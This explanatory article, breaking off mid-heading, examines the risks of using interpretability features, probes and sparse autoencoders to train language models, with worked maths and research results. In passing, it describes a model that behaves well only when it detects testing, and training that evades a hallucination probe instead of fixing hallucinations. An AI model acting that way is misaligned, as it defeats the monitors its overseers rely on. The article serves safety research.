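# The risks of using interpretability features to train language models

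## Features, probes and the ways they enter training

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network represents internally and how it computes its outputs. In large language models, its tools can find numerical patterns that correspond to concepts such as toxicity, the language of a text or uncertainty about a fact. Researchers have mostly used these tools to inspect finished models or to monitor them in use. Developers now also use them during training, to choose examples, to penalise an unwanted concept or to reward a wanted one. Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls its version "intentional design". The approach is appealing partly because some properties are hard to judge from a model's text alone. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an online essay, gives the example of a model that behaves well only because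 it has detected signs that it is being tested.

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement, such as an invented court ruling. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave long model-written answers to a stronger model with web search, which marked names, dates and citations as supported or unsupported. They then trained a small classifier to predict those marks from the answering model's internal activations, without search. They used it as a monitor, and in one demonstration they stopped an answer as soon as the classifier's score crossed a threshold. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used similar classifiers as a monitor and trained two more to score how well a model withdrew or corrected a flagged claim. Those scores became part of the reward in further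 training.

If a developer uses a classifier only to monitor a model, its scores are about as reliable as its known error rate suggests. Once training pushes the score up, that error rate is no longer a dependable guide. The score may rise because the model writes better corrections, or because the model has drifted towards text or activations that the classifier misjudges, and the developer cannot tell which from the score alone. The developer may also lose the ability to use the same classifier to check the model after training.

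### Activations, features and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides interpretability tools for models including Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Activations depend on the input, but the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, are the same for every input.

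A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a single unit, that researchers take to stand for a concept. Its label is a hypothesis, and a feature or label is faithful if it correctly describes what the model represents or computes. To read a feature with direction w from an activation h, one takes the dot product w·h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The Qwen Team examined a case in which a model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. One feature associated with Chinese text was highly active, and suppressing it brought the answer back to English.

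A probe finds a direction for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations with labels, "hallucinated" or "supported", and fits a vector w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

comes out near 1 for hallucinated examples and near 0 for supported ones. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For h = (1.6, 1.2) the sum is 3.2 − 1.2 − 1 = 1, so p is about 0.73. For h = (0.6, 1.2) the sum is −1 and p is about 0.27. Fitting a plain probe like this one changes only w and b and leaves the model alone. Prasad and colleagues used a more elaborate kind that combines the activations of several tokens, but it too turns activations into a probability.

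A probe learns from its labels, including the wrong ones, so a hallucination probe's score is an imperfect measure of truth even before anyone trains a model against it. Obeso and colleagues had a person recheck 50 of the automatic labels, and the person agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test on passages with planted errors, the automatic labelling caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

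AUROC, the usual summary of a probe's accuracy, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the plain probe reached 0.87, against 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings spread. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but anyone who uses a probe has to pick one. Recall is the share of real positives that the detector flags at that cut-off, and precision is the share of flagged items that are positive. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the same probe had a recall of 0.65, so it missed about a third of the hallucinated entities despite its AUROC of 0.87. The monitor of Prasad and colleagues had a precision of 0.85 on the trained model's output, so about 15 of every 100 flagged claims were sound.

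A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no concept chosen in advance. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from a version with this encoder and decoder:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + e)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, c and e are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, the matching column of D is that feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Training minimises

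‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus a constant λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty on strengths keeps most of them at zero. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that they got better results by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z, a rule they call TopK.

A two-dimensional example shows how the TopK rule works. The dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the encoder uses the same directions with zero offsets, and k = 1. For h = (1.6, 1.2), the encoder computes 1.6, 1.2 and 2.0 and keeps only the 2.0. The decoder returns 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6), which equals h. For h = (1, 0.2), the largest entry is 1.0, so the decoder returns (1, 0) and the 0.2 in the second coordinate is lost.

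In practice, dictionaries have far more features than the activations have dimensions. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B have about 65,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Even at these sizes, SAEs lose a good deal of the information in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

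After an SAE has learned its features, a researcher, or more often another language model, labels each one by reading the passages in which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic grader gave the explanation "stop" a high score for this feature. The label has good recall because it covers the cases in which the feature is active, but poor precision because it also covers every other use of the word. A developer who trained against this feature believing it meant "stop" would be acting on something much narrower.

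### How training changes the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from what the developer wants. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. An optimiser moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many thousands of times. Calculating the gradient means working backwards from the loss through every step that produced it, so those steps must be smooth enough to differentiate.

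A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then refine it in what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model prompts paired with good answers, and the loss falls as the model assigns those answers a higher probability.

Preference training uses pairs instead: one prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do this with an ordinary loss, and their method, DPO, is now standard. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

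r(y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability from a fixed reference model, normally the starting point, and β is a constant. An answer that has become more likely has a positive r. The loss for the pair is

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

If training starts from the reference model, both values of r are initially zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as r for the chosen answer rises relative to r for the rejected one, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly contribute more to the gradient. The formula doesn't include the reason the chosen answer is better, so the model can learn any regular difference between the chosen and rejected answers, intended or not.

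In reinforcement learning the developer supplies no answers. The model, called the policy in this literature, samples its own answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a number, the reward, and the update makes high-reward answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences. Developers often subtract a penalty for drift, so that the quantity to maximise is

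average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the current model have moved from those of the starting model. Text consists of discrete tokens, and for that reason, as Rafailov and colleagues note, one cannot differentiate this objective directly. The optimiser gets a number for each sampled answer and no gradient from the grader to show how a different wording would have raised it.

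### Four entry points

A training signal is anything that changes the model's weights through data, loss, altered activations or reward. A feature or probe can supply a signal through any of these four routes. In practice, the routes differ mostly in whether gradients pass through the interpretability tool.

When a developer uses an interpretability tool to choose training data, the tool's readings affect the trained model only through the choice of text. The developer runs the tool over candidate examples, keeps, discards or writes examples according to the readings, and then trains on the resulting text as usual. For example, the Qwen Team looked for safety-related SAE features that no example in a sample of existing training data activated. They had a language model write new examples from the features' labels, and kept an example only if it activated the feature it was written for.

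A developer can also write the reading into the loss, and then gradients do pass through the tool. To stop models from slipping into the wrong language, the Qwen Team added this term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

λ × Σ max(0, f(h) − m)

Here f(h) is the SAE encoder's value for a feature before any cut-off, m is that feature's usual average, and the sum runs over the features of the unwanted language. The optimiser differentiates through the encoder and back into the model's weights. Differentiating the two-number probe above gives the gradient p(1 − p)w, which at h = (1.6, 1.2) is about (0.39, −0.20). The score therefore falls fastest when the first number decreases and the second increases by half as much. Every training step uses an exact gradient of this kind to change the reading, whether or not the underlying concept changes with it.

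Developers can also alter the activations themselves. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + sd, where s is the strength. Ablation removes the direction. If the alteration is in place during fine-tuning, the model learns its task with the concept artificially strong or absent, and the developer can remove the alteration afterwards. Gradients flow through the altered activations to the earlier layers, but the loss does not include the feature's reading, so it does not directly push that reading up or down. The model may still learn to compensate for the change. Developers can also use steering just to produce text. The Qwen Team steered a model into endless repetition, a fault that rarely occurs on its own, and included the resulting answers in reinforcement learning as examples to avoid.

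Finally, the probe's score can be used as a reward, as in the hallucination experiment. The score is then a number attached to a sampled answer, and no gradient passes through the probe. As a precaution, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy, an unchanged earlier version of the model, so the model in training could affect the score only through the text it wrote. If the probes had run on the model in training, changes in its activations could have affected the score too.

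*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists how much protection the missing gradient gives as an open question. One commenter on the essay guessed that a reward would do more harm than a loss term, because a gradient through one probe would mostly spoil that probe, whereas learning from reward might affect many. A more reassuring observation in the comments is that an ordinary reward model with a linear output is itself much like a probe on the last layer, and developers have used such models without obvious damage to interpretability. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model normally reads the activations of its own separate network, which makes it closer to the frozen-copy arrangement than to a probe on the model in training.

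### Goodhart's law and the comparison with a test set

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is optimised. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The two-number probe shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number rises with the model's uncertainty about a fact, and the second rises with cautious wording, which happened to go with true statements in the labelled examples. Both numbers therefore helped the probe classify those examples. At (1.6, 1.2) the probe gives 0.73. Reducing the first number to 0.6 lowers the score to 0.27, and so does raising the second to 3.2 instead. Training that favours low scores tends to produce whichever change is easier. If that is cautious wording, the probe will flag fewer hallucinations in text that has as many as before.

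Learning the intended behaviour may be easier for a model than evading the probe. Prasad and colleagues concluded that this was the case in their experiment, but added that more optimisation might reverse the result. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and its strength in a given case has to be measured.

Lambert distinguishes this kind of over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does improve on the measure, even on new examples, but the measure no longer tracks the goal. Typically, performance on the true goal improves for a while, then gets worse as the measured score keeps rising. Scoring more prompts with the same probe will not reveal the turning point, but a different measure might.

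Machine learning developers have long guarded against overfitting by setting aside a test set and never training on it. Some AI safety researchers want to treat interpretability the same way. A developer would train on behaviour alone and save the interpretability tools for an audit, an examination of the trained model for unwanted behaviour or goals. A less strict version allows some tools in training and holds out another as a separate check. The analogy is imperfect because two tools that read the same activations may well fail together. Critics of the approach also doubt that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a test set.

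Whenever a feature has supplied a training signal, a developer has to check separately whether the model's behaviour improved and whether the feature is still an accurate detector. Checking behaviour requires a measure that wasn't used in training. For language-switching, the developer can count the answers that contain stray Chinese. To test the feature, someone has to collect activations from the trained model, label them independently and check whether the feature's readings still agree with the labels, for example whether the Chinese feature is still active when the model writes Chinese. A penalty might remove the stray Chinese but also ruin the feature as a detector, so that auditors can no longer rely on it. Or it might lower the feature's readings without changing the answers, and a developer who checks only the readings will wrongly report a success.

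## How faithful features and attributions are before training uses them

Features and probes make errors before anyone trains a model against them, and training then builds those errors into the weights. When researchers say that a feature "represents" a concept, they may mean any of five things, each of which can be false while the others are true. For the feature that the Qwen Team linked to stray Chinese in English answers, the claims and their tests are:

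| Claim | For the Chinese feature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The feature detects the concept | It is active on Chinese text and inactive on other text | Score it on labelled text that played no part in choosing it, including unfamiliar kinds of text |
| The label is right | "Chinese text" describes it better than "non-Latin characters" | Use the label alone to predict where the feature will be active in new text |
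| The feature is causal | The model switches language partly because of it | Change the feature, rerun the model, and compare with an equally large change in a random direction |
| The attribution is right | If its score says that removing it will raise the loss by 0.6, the loss rises by 0.6 | Remove the feature and measure the loss |
| The dictionary covers what matters | Nothing outside the dictionary also drives the switch | Replace activations with their reconstructions and check which behaviour and information survive |

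The Qwen Team stopped the switch on one prompt by suppressing the feature. This supports the claim that the feature caused the switch on that prompt, but it is not evidence that the label is right or that the feature is active on all Chinese text.

### Detecting a concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and publicly available SAEs. For each question, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples, and fitted a plain probe to only those features. They compared this method with a plain probe on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

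Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some wins by chance. To avoid this, the researchers imitated a developer choosing from a "quiver" of methods. For each question, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes in the quiver and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then tried conditions they expected to favour SAEs: as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test text of a different kind from the training text. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them.

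One apparent success of SAE probes depended on a weak baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat competing probes on 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, that share rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. It fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also combine tokens.

These results don't show that SAE features are false. As Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage over raw activations. They also found an SAE feature, active on ungrammatical sentences, that beat the plain probe by a wide margin on sentences that were apparently mislabelled in the dataset. An SAE learns without labels, so it doesn't learn labelling errors. But a developer who has decent labels will usually get a better detector from a plain probe on the raw activations.

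A feature with a good score can also be a narrow detector. A feature for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing it with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations. It was inactive on the French phrase and weaker in every other language tested than in English. In another dataset, a feature active mainly on full stops distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. The machine-written samples more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. A plain probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation, so the fault was in the dataset and either tool would pass it on.

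### Whether the label is right

A feature can detect a concept well and still have the wrong label. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The usual check on a feature's label is to give a language model the label and some passages with marked words, and ask it which marked words the feature is active on. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to randomized networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the activations and scored the labels of 100 features from each SAE. In the larger models, scores for the random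 networks were similar to those for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared.

Even in a random network, a word produces a similar activation whenever it occurs, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word and the label will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens, and that they didn't become broader in later layers as features from trained models did. They argue that the SAE could be correctly describing the little that a random network does. Even so, a developer can't tell from a high label score whether a feature reflects something the model has learned or just a common word in the text.

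Tests that use human labels are better at distinguishing a trained network from a random one. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a similar comparison on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Scores for the features' labels were only slightly higher for the trained network, but probing with a few features separated the two clearly. The random network scored higher on one test of targeted edits, so no single test is enough.

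In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and kept parts of the SAE at or near random values. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's. A third let the decoder's directions move, but only while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) On standard tests, these restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a fact without disturbing others.

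So probing with a few features can distinguish a trained language model from a random one, but it hardly distinguishes a trained SAE from a partly random one. A likely reason is that when a model represents a concept, some feature in a dictionary of 70,000 will correlate with it, whether or not the SAE has isolated the concept. The third restriction is looser than it sounds, though, and left these SAEs room to learn something real. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, and in a space of 2,304 dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to it.

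### Whether the feature is causal

A feature can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it. For example, a probe may predict whether an answer is correct even though the probe's direction plays no part in producing the answer. To test whether a feature helps cause a behaviour, a researcher has to change the feature and rerun the model. Ablation removes the feature and shows whether the behaviour depends on it. Patching copies in the feature's value from another prompt and shows whether that value is enough to produce the behaviour.

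Patching and ablation can disagree. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, patching any one of several carriers can flip a decision even though removing any one doesn't. Suppose a model answers yes when two features add up to at least 1. On a prompt where each has strength 1, removing either leaves a total of 1, so the answer is still yes. On a prompt where both are 0, setting either to 1 changes the answer from no to yes. A developer who relied on ablation would dismiss both features, while one who relied on patching might penalise only one and leave the other to produce the same answer.

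Changing a feature can also have effects well beyond the target behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) checks for this by setting the feature to zero and measuring how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change, not only those that matter for the task. If they all shift, the feature is causal but not specific, and suppressing it in training will probably alter other behaviour.

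### Whether another SAE finds the same features

If SAE features are the units in which a model computes, different SAEs trained on the same model should find the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on three language models, using activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

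They paired every feature of the smaller-budget SAE with exactly one feature of the reference so that total cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder's directions and the decoder's. A feature had a counterpart if both pairings picked the same partner. For a strict match, both cosine similarities also had to exceed 0.7. The strict matches, as percentages of all features, were:

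| Model and SAE design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens. ReLU is the older design, which penalizes feature strengths.

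Reconstruction quality barely reflected these differences. For the BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of its predictive performance the model kept when reconstructions replaced its activations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the 5-million-token SAEs scored only 0.007 below the reference.

At 5 million tokens, 66.6% of those BatchTopK features had a counterpart, but this was a much looser criterion than a strict match. In a moderately similar pair from the ReLU SAEs, one feature's label was about medical words, especially cancer, while its counterpart's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a very similar pair, both labels described comparative adjectives.

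The matches were still increasing with the amount of data, so the table doesn't show how well two SAEs with the full budget would agree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) kept the data the same and changed only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. By this more lenient standard, an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any.

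Setting the stable features to zero damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than setting four times as many unstable ones to zero. The labels of unstable features tended to describe fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to train on a common concept, but less so for one interested in rare behaviour, because unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones. A feature that matters little on average may matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active.

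Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together filled much the same region of activation space in every SAE, possibly because some concepts take up a plane or a larger space rather than a single direction. If a concept occupies a plane, one SAE may have features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). For the activation (1, 1), two features of strength 1 are active in the first SAE, and one of strength 1.41 is active in the second. Both reconstructions are right. But a developer who removed only the first SAE's first feature would leave (0, 1), which has half of the original vector's squared length.

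Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They pooled features from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and built a new dictionary from them. After some further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

### Whether the dictionary covers what matters

SAEs lose information, as Gao and colleagues found with GPT-4, and even an SAE that reconstructs its input well may not have found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They made each vector of 100 numbers by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, some used much more often than others. They then trained SAEs with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

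All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the vectors. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, so the result depends heavily on the design. Real activations are not sums of random directions, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The more general worry is that SAEs miss rare features, because they reduce reconstruction loss mainly by representing what occurs often, and much of the behaviour safety researchers want to prevent is rare.

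A developer can directly test how well an SAE's dictionary covers a single concept. If a probe on the raw activations detects the concept much better than a probe on the SAE's features, the dictionary has lost part of the concept or spread it over many features. The developer can also fit a probe to h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If that probe detects the concept, the concept is partly outside the dictionary.

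### Gradient attribution

Once a developer has a set of features, they often need to find those that contribute most to a behaviour. Measuring each contribution by ablation requires rerunning the model once per feature, which is slow for thousands of features on many prompts. Gradient attribution estimates all the contributions from a single backward pass.

Let d be the feature's direction, a its strength on a given token (many papers call this number its activation too), and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector h. The attribution is

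A = a × (d · g).

Removing the feature changes h to h − ad. For a small change, the loss changes by roughly the gradient times the change, which is −a(d · g), or −A. If a = 3 and d · g = −0.2, then A = −0.6, so removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* gives a version for comparing two prompts that replaces a with the difference in the feature's strength between them.

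Now suppose the developer removes the feature, reruns the model, and finds that the loss rises by only 0.1. The gradient is the slope at the current strength, and the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero. Later layers can break that assumption. For example, a unit in a later layer might output the amount by which the feature's strength exceeds 2.5, and zero below that. Each unit of output lowers the loss by 0.2. At strength 3, the output is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2. Reducing the strength from 3 to 2.5 raises the loss by 0.1 and turns the later unit off, so removing the remaining 2.5 has no effect.

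Gradient-based attribution can just as easily underestimate a feature's effect. If the later unit passes on the feature's strength up to a ceiling of 2, a small change at strength 3 doesn't affect the output, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. Yet removing the feature takes the output from 2 to 0 and raises the loss by 0.4. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how a gradient taken at one point produces this error where the loss is locally flat.

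Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens, can cause similar errors. A model converts attention scores into weights that add up to 1, and most weights are close to 0 or 1, where small changes in the score barely affect them. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. An estimate based on tiny changes will miss this increase in the weight.

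### Testing attribution against exact measurements

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares gradient estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Most of the comparisons concern attention heads rather than SAE features. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, went from 7% for one model on a number-comparison task to 69% for another on a fact-recall task. The error was above 40% in all five fact-recall tests.

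They traced the error mainly to the later layers. Write δ for the change to the activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the model's output, which describes how the slope changes. The error is then

½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder.

The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so one can't judge gradient attribution's error from the component alone. In GPT-2, one attention head had the 7th-largest true effect out of 144. Gradient attribution underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a developer who kept only the top ten would have missed it.

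Estimates for SAE features were far more accurate in a smaller test. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, the correlation between estimated and true effects was at least 0.9996. This is probably because the error grows with the square of the change, and removing a single feature is usually a small change. This result is the most relevant one for someone who plans to train with SAE features, but it comes from one simple task (working out which of two people received something) in a small, old model. Whether it holds for fact recall in a large model is unknown.

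Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between full strength and zero. In the example with the threshold of 2.5, the dot product is −0.2 for the first sixth of the way and zero after that, so its average is −0.033. Multiplying by 3 gives −0.1, which matches the rerun. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a version of this method for finding circuits, the small parts of a network that account for a behaviour. Zhang and Wang compared circuits on six tasks, and that version beat plain gradients on all six by one measure of faithfulness but on only three by another.

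Zhang and Wang's method adds the ½δᵀHδ term, which requires one more backward pass. Applied in five small steps, it cut the error from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on the task of finding the recipient. For one model on fact recall, the error only fell from 69% to 64%. A single large step sometimes increased the error, and doubled it for the same model on the recipient task.

Another approach is to measure a few components exactly and use their errors to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that many errors on a given prompt have the same sign, so they shifted the other estimates by the median error of the measured sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates exactly. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in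 average effects by 75% to 79% on fact completion but increased it by 52% for one model on another task. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on SAE features. They also caution that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee an accurate account of several components changed together. For example, removing just one of the two interchangeable features described earlier does nothing, but removing both changes the answer.

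### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph extends the idea to chains of features, with arrows that show how much each feature contributes to later ones and to the output. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a method that builds such graphs in a "replacement model", where a transcoder replaces parts of the original network. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate what those parts compute instead of reconstructing a single activation.

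*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines an arrow from a source to a target as the source's strength times a fixed weight between them. With a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4, the source adds 1.2 to the target. The weight is fixed because the method freezes the parts of the network that would otherwise respond to the change. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the replacement model is linear and its attention is frozen. The nonlinearity that made the estimate of 0.6 wrong therefore can't occur within the graph, but it can still occur in the original model. The graph also won't show the effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

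*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same test to an image generator, removing features from the original model. For 870 pairs of features in each graph, the researchers removed one feature and compared the change in the other with the graph's prediction. They judged the accuracy similar to that of earlier work on a language model. The targets came from their case studies, so the result may not represent graphs in general. A graph can help a developer choose which features to test, but the developer should run the ablation before using the graph to guide training.

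### What each error does in training

A small but consistent fault in a detector can matter more than a larger random one, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of training steps, while systematic errors push the weights in the same direction every time. A developer who penalised the English "living room" feature would have little reason to expect a change in the model's French. Penalising the full-stop feature to make a model sound more human might make it leave out its final full stops.

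If a feature's label is wrong, training can change the wrong concept while appearing to succeed. Suppose a developer wants fewer invented citations and suppresses a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature actually represents Italy. Training would reduce the feature's activation as intended and make the model worse at discussing Italy.

How much it matters that a feature causes a behaviour depends on how training uses the feature. A feature used to choose data only needs to detect the right examples, whether or not the model uses it. Causality matters a great deal when the feature is used in a loss term or ablated during fine-tuning. Suppressing a feature that only accompanies a behaviour can lower the feature's activation without changing the behaviour, and the same may happen when only one of two interchangeable features is suppressed.

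Wrong attributions lead a developer to choose the wrong features. An overestimate, such as an attribution of 0.6 when the true effect is 0.1, wastes effort on a feature with little influence and risks side effects for almost no benefit. An underestimate leaves an important feature out of the training signal. If the error reverses the sign, training will suppress a helpful feature or strengthen a harmful one. Even correct attributions can go out of date as training changes the model's weights, so a developer who reuses them through a long training run has to check them again.

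Gaps in an SAE's dictionary affect data selection and loss penalties differently. When developers use an SAE to look for concepts missing from the training data, they will miss any concept the SAE never learned, and rare concepts are the most likely to be left out. A loss term that penalises a feature puts no direct pressure on parts of the concept that other features carry or that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Since another SAE may divide the same concept differently, two developers whose SAEs reconstruct equally well could pick different examples or penalise different directions, and end up with different models.

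## Selecting and generating training data with features

Using features to choose training data is the least direct way to train with them, but inaccurate features can still lead a developer to discard useful texts or keep harmful ones.

### From candidate texts to a training set

Selection begins with a reader model, a language model for which someone has already trained an SAE. It can be a different model from the one the developer wants to train. The developer runs every candidate text through the reader and records each feature's strength on each token. A text of 200 tokens gives 200 lists of strengths, which the developer pools into one. Max pooling keeps each feature's highest strength in the text, so a feature for threats can still score high on a long story with only one threat. Mean pooling averages each feature's strength over the tokens, which reflects how much of the text concerns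 that feature's concept. Many methods also set a threshold and count a feature as active only above it.

To build a varied dataset, a developer picks texts that together have high coverage, meaning the share of relevant features that at least one chosen text activates. Suppose text A activates features 1, 2 and 3, text B activates 2 and 3, and text C activates only 4. If there is room for two texts, a greedy algorithm takes A and then C, because B would add no new features. To improve a particular skill, a developer instead compares each text's pooled feature activation strengths with those of a few examples of the task and picks the closest texts.

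Coverage can be graded, so that each further example of a feature counts for less. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) selected images using a score that sums log(1 + s) over all features, where s is a feature's total strength in the images chosen so far. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the score, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10, so the algorithm gradually shifts to rarer concepts. They tested it on photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. With a tenth of the images, the group with the lowest accuracy reached 68.6%, against 61.0% for the best competing method and 52.3% for random selection. But favouring rare concepts too strongly could lower accuracy on tasks that depend on recurring evidence.

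### Selecting for diversity

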